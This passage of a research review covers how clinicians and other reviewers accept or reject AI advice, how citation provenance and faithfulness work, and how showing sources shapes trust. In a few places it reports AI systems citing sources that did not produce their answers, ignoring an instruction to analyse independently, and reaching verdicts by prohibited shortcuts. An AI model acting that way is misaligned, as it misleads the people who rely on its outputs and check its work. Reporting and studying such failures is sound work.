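The researchers attribute the harm to a second mistake. The radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. A faint shadow that makes a radiologist a little suspicious has probably raised the AI's figure too, so the radiologist counts it twice. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas combining the two sources correctly would have lowered them. The same radiologists therefore gave the AI too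 little weight overall but too much in some cases.

Distrust doesn't seem to be the reason. In a final survey, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Simply copying the AI would not have been best either, because radiologists could use the clinical history, which the model lacked and which made them more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. That advice assumes that radiologists keep making the same mistakes. If they learned to combine the AI's output with their own information correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who sees that output.

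Fact-checkers may have a similar problem. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy published an interview about an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than if they had always adopted its answer.

### Doctors who scored below the model they could consult

In the best-known study of language models, run in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could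 easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The trial did not measure whether the doctors saw the right answers and rejected them. For the model's solo runs, the researchers refined a prompt and entered the whole case with all the questions. The doctors had an ordinary chat window, and 16 of the 25 with access had previously used the chatbot less than once a month or not at all. A doctor who typed in a narrow question may never have seen the answer that would have scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that doctors dismissed correct suggestions, but as Sánchez points out, the trial tested none of them. The scoring may also have favoured the model because it gave points for listing relevant findings, which a chatbot does quickly and at length.

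A trial from the following winter supports the simpler explanation that doctors did not get the full benefit of the tool. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring system with 70 physicians and a customised GPT-4. This time, participants had to paste the full case into the chat. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then pasted in the case with their own answers and got a summary of where they and the AI agreed and differed.

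Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using only conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly different from either group that used it. Most of the gap that Goh and colleagues found had disappeared, though the underlying model was of the same generation. If doctors routinely rejected correct advice, making sure they saw it should have helped much less.

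Comparing the two trials requires caution. By early 2025, physicians had more experience with chatbots. The 75% also comes from the first answers of a group that answered before consulting the AI, so some of that group's improvement may come from looking at the case again. Still, GPT-4 could help physicians even in the earlier period. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial that began in the same month as Goh's, in which 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher.

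### Newer experiments that count both errors

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the answer-twice method of Schemmer and colleagues with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI's answer to each, with sources, and could change their own.

In 171 cases, the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. The physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of those cases but not in the other 61. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the physicians gave up their right answer in 17. The two error rates are almost equal, at 36% and 35%. But because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong, failing to take right advice led to more than three times as many wrong answers as giving up a right answer did.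 Overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear specialists and residents in Seoul to classify 100 pictures of the eardrum, first alone and three months later with an AI's classification. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 pictures. In 499 of the 1,300 pairs of readings, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. On the second reading, the clinicians gave the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and a different one in 104.

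The 13 clinicians rejected a right answer from the AI at least 55 times and accepted a wrong one 16 times. The final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the acceptances but only 31.7% of the rejections, and 71 rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis. The AI may also have been wrong in some of those 71 cases, because there were three possible answers. But it was wrong on only five pictures, which gives 65 readings across the 13 clinicians. In at least 49 of those readings, the clinician either rejected the AI's answer and made the right diagnosis (33) or accepted the wrong answer (16). At most 16 of the 71 rejections could therefore have been of a wrong answer, which leaves at least 55 rejections of a right one.

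The three professors followed the AI in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. They were the most accurate group without AI, at 78.7%, but with it they reached 89.7% while the senior residents reached 93.8%. Three people can't represent all senior specialists, and the researchers kept only pictures on which two experts had agreed. That removed the ambiguous ones, where a professor's scepticism would probably have been more useful.

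The evidence from ordinary clinics is less clear. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot at two Chinese hospitals. It interviewed patients and wrote a report, with suggested diagnoses and tests, for the specialist they were about to see. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report, and nearly two-thirds rated the tool useful for their decisions. Yet a statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes they wrote after reading the reports from the notes they wrote without them.

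This could mean that the specialists ignored the suggestions, but they may also have reached the same conclusions as the chatbot on their own. The diagnoses in the reports and the specialists' notes matched in two-thirds of the cases that the researchers compared. The two rarely contradicted each other, and many of the remaining notes were blank. Without a record of what the specialists thought before they read the reports, nobody can count how often they rejected correct advice.

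### The same advice from a machine or a colleague

An experiment can reveal algorithm aversion by changing only the stated source of the advice. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's work, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which should have earned 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw work with only one correct answer, which should have earned 2, so the suggestion was too lenient.

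When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap between the two labels was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no measurable difference.

The experiment cannot show whether teachers reject right advice, because every suggested mark was wrong. Teachers left a large part of the error in place even when the mark came from a colleague, and somewhat more when a harsh mark came from an AI. They therefore accepted wrong advice from both sources, but deferred more to the AI when the mark was harsh. This counts against a general aversion to machines, because teachers who disliked AI advice should have corrected the AI's marks more than the colleague's.

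The teachers' stated attitudes suggested the opposite. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade pupils was −1.03. Goulas and colleagues attribute the result to teachers seeing a harsh AI as more competent and accountable than a harsh colleague. That explanation is weak, because they asked about these perceptions only after the teachers had given their marks, and the teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both situations. The task was also unusually easy, since anyone could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers. With an essay, teachers might rely more on the suggestion, or they might trust their own reading over it.

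### Advice that fits what a person already thinks

A reviewer can also accept advice that confirms an existing belief and reject advice that contradicts it. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology*, a review of AI in ear, nose and throat medicine, cites Alon-Barkat and Busuioc for this idea, which they call selective adherence. It leads the same reviewer to accept wrong advice and reject right advice. For example, a caseworker who thinks families from one neighbourhood are likely to cheat might accept the software's fraud warnings about those families and dismiss its warnings about others. The overall acceptance rate may look normal, and someone would have to compare the two groups to notice the problem.

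Rejecting advice that contradicts one's own view is not always a bias, however. Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time and an AI 80% of the time, there are two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the doctor is:

(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

The doctor should usually stick with the first answer. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%, and the doctor should usually switch. So researchers have to know how accurate both the doctor and the AI are before they can call resistance to contradictory advice a mistake.

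Evidence on professionals is mixed. According to earlier research cited in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a reanalysis of data from Agarwal's experiment, finds that when the AI was fairly certain, radiologists with extreme views changed their estimates more if it contradicted them, and those with middling views changed theirs less. The two findings may be compatible, because a large change in an estimate doesn't always change the diagnosis. A radiologist who first puts the probability of a condition at 5% could raise it to 40% after seeing an AI estimate of 90%, and still decide that the condition is probably absent.

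The clearest example, from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), involves quiz teams rather than professionals. Teams could get answers from two AI systems. When both gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take the other's right advice 64.5% of the time. A second system that shares the reviewer's mistake can therefore make good advice easier to dismiss. A hospital that adds a second AI as a safeguard could have the same problem.

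### Why one profession makes both errors

Radiologists accepted wrong grades for mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but gave too little weight to advice from a good AI in Agarwal's. The results are compatible because people accept advice more readily in some cases than in others.

Difficulty matters because it makes people less sure of themselves. In Agarwal's experiment, the AI helped when radiologists were uncertain about a case. But images that are hard for a person can be hard for the AI as well, and its uncertain outputs were the ones that did harm. On easy cases, a radiologist who feels sure has little reason to study the AI's output, and will miss the occasional case where it has found something real.

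Confidence is an imperfect guide because people are sometimes confident when they are wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* describes a common view of the research, in which experts rely on advice too little and novices too much. The Seoul professors fit that pattern. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses of their own data in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would gain from the AI. Radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately gained more.

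Past false alarms can lead the same person to both reject right advice and accept wrong advice from the same tool. Suppose software screens 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have a dangerous condition. It flags nine of those 10, but also flags 50 healthy patients.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| No alarm | 940 | 1 | 99.9% |

A doctor who works with this software learns, correctly, that its alarms are usually false and that it is almost always right when it raises no alarm. This makes the doctor more likely to dismiss the nine real alarms and to overlook the one patient the software missed.

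How readily a doctor should dismiss an alarm depends on the stakes. If missing a real case is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary check, signal detection theory gives a threshold of (9 ÷ 50) × 20 = 3.6. The doctor should dismiss an alarm only when the other signs are at least 3.6 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real one. A doctor who dismisses alarms out of habit ignores those signs.

Experience with the tool doesn't necessarily correct the habit, because doctors who check a false alarm find out that it was false, but those who dismiss a real one may never hear what happened to the patient. More complete feedback can make people rely on AI more, at least outside the professions. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021), about 1,500 people recruited online predicted whether couples who had met at speed dating would want a second date. Participants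 who learned the outcome after each prediction gave the AI's advice more weight, and this feedback had a larger and more consistent effect than explaining how the AI worked. Their predictions improved only modestly, though, so some of the extra reliance was misplaced.

Timing also matters, because people may anchor on whichever answer comes first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, overall scores did not differ significantly between physicians who saw the AI's analysis first and those who saw it second, but the first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI did better than physicians working alone, so an order that encouraged them to accept its answers was likely to raise their scores, but the same order could lower scores if the AI were less accurate.

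Asking the doctor to answer first has a further weakness if the AI is given that answer. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so and that the doctor's answer influenced its analysis. A doctor whose first answer was wrong could then get the same answer back as a second opinion.

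## What data provenance can and cannot tell a reviewer

If an AI has seen a doctor's answer and repeats it as a second opinion, the doctor cannot tell from the text that the AI had seen it. A log of the AI's inputs would show that it had. Data provenance includes that log and several other records, which reviewers can use to answer different questions.

In a hypothetical case, an anaesthetist preparing for a knee operation on 17 March reads an AI summary of the patient's record, which includes the sentence "Takes no blood thinners, so hospital guidance allows a spinal anaesthetic." If the patient does take a blood thinner, the injection could cause bleeding around the spinal cord.

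| Record | The anaesthetist's question | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | What did the model learn from, and up to what date? | The medical texts and other data that shaped the model |
| Case data | Which facts about this patient did the model have? | The patient's record as it stood on 3 March |
| Retrieved documents | What reference material did it look up? | The hospital's guidance on anaesthesia |
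| Supporting passage | Which words in a source back this sentence? | A line in the medication list |
| Processing history | What happened between the record and the screen? | The model version, the time of the run, a nurse's edit |

The provenance of training data tells a reviewer about the model in general. The anaesthetist might learn from it that the model is older than a new drug, but it rarely explains a particular sentence. For a summary, the provenance of the case data usually matters more. But the "sources" a product offers are usually retrieved documents or supporting passages, so a summary can have a citation for every sentence without giving the date of the record it is based on.

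### How software makes these records

The simplest method is to log what the model receives. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had AI systems investigate 750 cases from real hospital records, with questions such as whether staff had followed a protocol. The systems could reach the records only through tools that logged every retrieval and calculation, so anyone could replay an investigation afterwards. The surrounding software keeps this kind of log, so the log doesn't depend on the model's account of what it did.

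*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), builds provenance records from entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as the patient's record as it stood on 3 March. An activity, such as the run that generated the summary, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened. Here the agents include the model, the hospital and anyone who edited the text. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) treats each revision as a new entity, so the AI's draft stays separate from the nurse's version. A provenance record can also have its own provenance, which shows who made the record and when.

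PROV distinguishes using something from deriving something from it. If a painter mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas, the painter has used that paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Similarly, a log can show that the model received a cardiologist's letter, but not that the letter influenced the summary. PROV can record a derivation, but it doesn't specify how to establish one.

Citations usually come from retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection for relevant passages, numbers them and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer, including the citation numbers. It generates those numbers in the same way as the rest of the text, and can get them wrong in the same way.

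Other systems look for sources after the answer has been written. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) does this for research papers, claim by claim. A language model first breaks each paper into separate, checkable claims. When an answer arrives, the software breaks it into claims too and looks for matches in the papers. It flags claims in the answer that have no match, and claims in the papers that the answer left out. Ordinary citations don't show omissions, so the anaesthetist couldn't learn from a footnote that the summary had left out a heart condition.

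Automated matching also makes mistakes. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) replaced the correct page number in legal citations with a wrong one and asked GPT-5 whether the page supported the claim. In roughly two-thirds of the wrong citations GPT-5 accepted, its explanation attributed words to the page that were not there. A plain text search can catch an invented quotation but cannot judge whether a genuine one supports the claim.

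### Citations that did not produce the answer

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced the statement. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer from its training. If it does so and then cites a retrieved page that names Berlin, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Any system that finds its sources after writing the answer produces unfaithful citations, because those sources could not have influenced the answer.

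Models that cite as they write may do the same. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a small model answer questions from five passages. They then added four words of its answer to the end of a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in its input.

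The citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these did no better. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. The test doesn't quite show that, because it measures how easily a few matching words attract a citation, and nobody plants such words in ordinary documents. A citation that didn't move could also be unfaithful, since the model may already have had the information about Ledger.

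There is some evidence from inside a model that answering and citing are partly separate. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave a small Llama model simple factual questions, each with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. By swapping internal signals between the two runs, they found the parts of the model that led it to add a citation. These parts relied heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the question and the document. When they strengthened those parts by 20%, the model added over 90% of the citations it had been missing, and its answers hardly changed. Larger models answering harder questions may work differently.

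A reviewer checking only one sentence may not care whether its citation is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model relied on. If the cited passage supports the sentence, the check works however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more when the evidence conflicts. Suppose the model writes "no drug allergies" because most summaries contain that phrase, and a matching step links it to a form from 2019. The form supports the sentence, but a search for supporting passages may not find last month's note about a reaction to penicillin. Faithfulness also matters when someone corrects an old document and the hospital needs to know which summaries relied on it.

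### How often the source supports the claim

Recent medical studies give very different figures for how often AI outputs lack support, partly because they count different things. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who found that 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support.

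Four newer studies cover more recent systems:

- Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected Google's AI Overviews, the AI answers in its search results, for 3,611 health questions in September 2026.
- *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real biomedical sources from three models.
- Ekenci and Altan (2026), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, asked ChatGPT for references after each answer, and two reviewers compared the sources with the claims.
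- Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, set the strictest test. Fourteen models answered 222 questions from clinical guidelines, and every claim needed a word-for-word quotation that supported all its details.

| Study and what it checked | Fully supported | Partly supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues: cited statements | 57% | not counted separately | 43% |
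| *OpenBioRQ*: citations | 37% | 47% | 16% |
| Ekenci and Altan: sources, August 2026 | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues: claims by GPT-5 mini, the best model | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues: claims by Claude Opus 5 | 37% | 61% | 2% |

For Zhang and colleagues, the last column includes claims without a valid quotation.

In the studies that counted partial support separately, it was more common than no support. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin to prevent a complication of pregnancy, "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The quotation cited as support covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. A doctor who checks a citation like that finds the right topic and drug, and can easily miss that the starting week is unsupported.

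That doesn't mean the model invented the detail. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37% to 85%. Most of the shortfall came from quoting too little. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers had used a language model to generate the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines contained the answers.

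The percentages depend on who or what does the checking. Agnoli and colleagues used an automated checker that was stricter than people. They corrected for this to get 57%, but the true share could plausibly be between 45% and 69%. A further 21% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation. In *OpenBioRQ*, the share of unsupported citations was 11% instead of 16% when a different AI judge was used.

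Ekenci and Altan asked the same 61 questions in December 2024 and August 2026. The share of high-quality sources rose from 77% to 97%, while the share of fully supportive sources rose from 80% to 86%, a change that could be due to chance. A citation to a respected journal therefore does not guarantee that the article supports the claim.

### Five sources that are really one

The evidence for a claim can be thin even when every citation supports it. Suppose a nurse writes "allergic to penicillin" after an unclear phone call, and four later notes copy the entry. An AI summary could state the allergy and accurately cite all five notes, even though they all rest on that one call.

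Suppose a note is three times as likely to mention an allergy if the patient has it as if the patient doesn't, and the chance that the patient has it is 50% before the reviewer reads any notes. Five notes that mention the allergy, by people who each found out about it independently, multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, which raises the chance to 99.6%. Five copies of one such note multiply the odds by only 3, which raises the chance to 75%. Counting each copy as separate evidence is the same kind of double counting that misled the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment.

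*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models detect when several sources all depend on one. Twelve models received sets of five web pages about invented facts, such as the founding date of a fictional town. In 100 scenarios, all five pages ultimately depended on the same weak source, for example an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. An answer failed if it presented the fact as established.

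In those scenarios, the origin's wording could reveal that it was a weak source. The researchers therefore ran another test in which every page used the same neutral style and only the links between pages differed. All the pages led back to one origin in one version and to two independent origins in the other. The table shows how often eight of the models presented the fact as established, out of 100 cases each.

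| Model | One weak source | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 89 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 98 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 68 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 53 | 62 |
| o3 | 5 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 4 | 93 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus responded strongly to the links. Haiku and Sonnet did almost perfectly when the origin sounded doubtful, but often accepted a shared origin when the pages were neutral. Copied medical notes resemble the neutral pages, because a copied allergy entry seldom includes the original writer's doubts.

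Models could often identify a weak source but still present its claim as established. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly classified 97 of the 100 weak-source scenarios. But when it wrote its answer from its own prose summary of the pages, it presented the fact as established in 76 of them. Attaching its own classification to the summary reduced this to 3. GPT-4o-mini still failed in 22 of 30 scenarios when given a map of which page cited which, but in none when given a plain statement of the source type. The statement has to be correct, though. When a weaker model supplied the classifications, the models that received them presented the fact as established in 159 of the 164 cases where the classification was wrong.

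The scenarios were artificial, and the links between pages were always visible. In a real patient record, someone may have copied and pasted an entry without leaving a link, so the software would first have to detect the copying. Evidence from a single origin can also be excellent, as when five notes repeat one reliable laboratory result. Jiao and colleagues had no label for this case, so they added the number of independent sources to the record they released.

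### Support and correctness

Provenance is evidence about what supports an output, but it does not establish whether the output is correct. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, similarly distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's intended use.

For example, the medication list of 3 March supports the sentence about blood thinners, but a cardiologist prescribed the patient a blood thinner on 10 March. The summary is therefore dangerously wrong even though it is faithful to its data. Showing the record's date would alert the anaesthetist to the two missing weeks, but the anaesthetist would have to check the current medication list or ask the patient to learn what had changed. Published sources have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues point out that a claim that a guideline fully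 supports may be wrong because the guideline is out of date.

A reviewer who rejected every answer with a bad citation would reject some correct ones, such as the answer about Heath Ledger that cited a cartoon. In the hospital investigations by Chatrath and colleagues, 16 AI systems reached the correct verdict in 65% to 76% of cases. Counting only correct verdicts reached without a prohibited shortcut lowered the scores by 5 to 15 percentage points. A shortcut does no harm when the verdict is right anyway, but it gives a reviewer reason to trust the system less on the next case.

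Support from cited sources seems to predict an answer's correctness better in some tasks than in others. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians' final answers were correct 87.7% of the time when reviewers judged that at least one citation supported the AI's answer, and 65.5% when none did. Some of that gap may arise because easier questions have clearer literature. In Google's AI Overviews, Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the sources supported the statements and how the answers scored against physicians' criteria. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. One likely reason is that 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for missing content, which a reviewer cannot find by checking the statements present.

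## How showing the data behind an output affects trust

Zhang and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that readers often treat a citation as proof, so a citation alone can mislead them into thinking someone has checked the claim. Researchers have tested how people react to citations, to descriptions of training data, and to records of how a photograph or video was edited. Almost all the participants were lay people recruited online, and most of the experiments measured trust with questionnaires.

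### Training data

Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a website for a system that supposedly recognised facial expressions. According to the site, volunteers had labelled nearly 10,000 photographs to train the system. About half the participants then saw a sample in which every happy or sad face was labelled correctly, while the others saw one in which half the labels were wrong.

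The researchers then showed made-up results from the system to two of three groups. One group saw it classify four faces correctly. Another saw it classify two white people correctly and two Black people incorrectly. Everyone then rated three kinds of trust on seven-point scales: cognitive trust (the belief that the system is competent and reliable), affective trust (an emotional bond with it) and behavioural trust (willingness to act on its output). The behavioural trust ratings are questionnaire answers, so they don't measure reliance.

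Accurate labels raised the perceived credibility of the training data by about three points out of seven, and people who found the data more credible trusted the system more. The table shows how many points accurate labels added to each kind of trust by raising perceived credibility. The figures are for participants who had watched a video of a crowd worker labelling photographs, but they were similar for participants who labelled some themselves.

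| Results participants saw | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Behavioural trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 1.60 | 2.32 |
| All four faces right | 0.66 | 1.29 | 1.78 |
| Only the white faces right | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.39 |

After people saw biased results, accurate labels no longer made them think the system was more competent, but still made them more willing to act on its output. Chen and Sundar suggest that four examples may have looked like a one-off mistake. The questionnaire may also have contributed, because all five questions on cognitive trust were worded negatively and may have measured suspicion better than confidence.

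The sample of labels could not show why the system had failed on Black faces, because a data set can have perfect labels and still contain hardly any Black people. Accurate labels are a reason to expect the system to work in general, but a poor reason to overlook errors it has just made on one group.

The figures in the table may be too high. The researchers randomly assigned who saw accurate labels, but not who found the data credible. Someone who tends to trust technology may rate both the data and the system highly, and the analysis would count the high rating of the system as an effect of the data.

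Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, tested fuller descriptions of how the data were collected, which groups of people they included, what they were suitable for and what flaws they had. Twenty-seven people, from beginners to people with machine-learning experience, read descriptions for four hypothetical systems. The data for two of these, which recommended bail decisions and recognised facial expressions, had clear warning signs such as small or unbalanced samples. The data for the other two, which assessed university applicants and identified speakers, were fairly balanced.

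Median trust was 31 with balanced data and 26.5 with warning signs, on a scale from 6 to 42. Technical experience made no significant difference, but with groups of eight to ten people, the study could only have detected a large one. In interviews, 22 participants said the content of the descriptions affected their trust. The other five said they trusted the systems more just because the organisation had disclosed something.

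Some participants had thought too highly of the data until they read how it was prepared. One had assumed that a clever algorithm prepared it, and lost trust after reading that online workers had. But everyone in Anik and Bunt's study read a description of the data, so the study can't show whether such descriptions raise or lower trust overall. The warning signs also always appeared with the same two systems, and people may trust a bail algorithm less than speaker recognition regardless of the training data.

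There is little evidence about how professionals respond to being shown the training data behind an output. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives on Training Data Attribution Explanations* reports interviews with 10 practitioners about tools that trace an output to the training examples behind it. The end-users were open to the idea but did not prioritize it. That seems reasonable for someone reviewing single outputs, because training data rarely explain a single output.

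### Citations and ratings of trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants got answers without citations, and others got one or five citations per answer. The citations linked either to pages that a web search had found for that answer or to random pages from other people's questions.

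People trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones, although random citations raised trust less. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

The screen showed each citation only as a bracketed number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. For the rest, they could not tell a random link from a relevant one, which would explain why random links also raised trust. The lower ratings for random links probably came from people who looked at an address and saw that it had nothing to do with their question. When participants had looked, answers with random links scored 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citation, a difference that could be due to chance.

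Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as doubt leading people to check, in line with a philosophical account in which trusting someone means monitoring them less. But checking meant looking at the citation's web address, and seeing an irrelevant address could also have caused the doubt. Participants could not tell from the address alone whether the page supported the answer.

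Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read Google's AI answers to search questions on nine topics, from gun control to vaccine schedules. Reference links increased their trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken or invented links increased both as much as valid links did.

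The effect was larger among people without a college degree and among those who had not worked in technology. Links raised trust significantly for questions about inflation, police oversight and whether AI will replace jobs, but not for questions about healthcare, vaccines or four other subjects. Some of the variation between topics may be due to chance, because each topic had its own test.

These results do not show that links made people believe false answers, because Li and Aral changed only the links, not the text of the answers. Someone who trusts a sound answer with a broken link is wrong only about the link. Several of the questions, such as whether immigration takes jobs from citizens or creates them, also have no simple right answer against which to judge people's trust.

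The two experiments also found opposite relationships between clicking and trust. In Ding's, people who checked citations trusted the answers less, while in Li and Aral's, people who trusted the AI answers more clicked more often but spent less time on the content. People may click out of interest as well as doubt, so an organisation that counts clicks to measure how critically its staff read AI answers could be misled.

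### Sources and acceptance of wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured how people used right and wrong answers from a chatbot. They gave 308 US adults hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

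The last column gives d′, calculated here from the two acceptance rates. A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell wrong answers from right ones.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

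The negative scores arose because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Without help, participants found the chatbot's wrong answers more plausible than its right ones. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, whereas a general change in trust would have moved both in the same direction. Still, participants with sources could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and they accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

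When the chatbot was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources reduced participants' acceptance of its answers by ten percentage points. Yet it raised their confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, and their rating of how well the chatbot had justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90.

This helps to reconcile Kim's results with those of Ding and of Li and Aral. Average trust ratings can rise because most people are reassured by a source they don't open, while over-reliance can fall because a minority open the source, find that it contradicts the answer and change their minds. Ding and Li and Aral asked people about their trust, and Kim's team also measured their decisions.

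The quality of the sources matters too. A source can expose an error only if it contains the right information, as the sources in Kim and colleagues' study usually did. A random page or a dead link may make reviewers suspicious but cannot give them the correct answer. Kim and colleagues expect that poor sources would not help and might make wrong answers look more trustworthy. Many citations in real products are neither fully reliable nor useless because they support only part of a claim.

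Participants opened a source in only 318 of the 1,232 cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the chatbot was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them and 19.5% when there were no sources. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be that careful people both click more and answer better. Those who opened a source still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, perhaps because they opened a page that did not settle the question or skimmed past the passage that did.

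Whether to show sources alone or with an explanation depends on how often the AI is right. Kim's chatbot was right half the time, and participants got 52.6% of answers right with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would get about 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both. Adding explanations would help in that case because they lead people to accept more answers, whether right or wrong. But people would probably change how readily they accepted answers as they got used to the more accurate chatbot.

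### Signs of reliability that readers could not check

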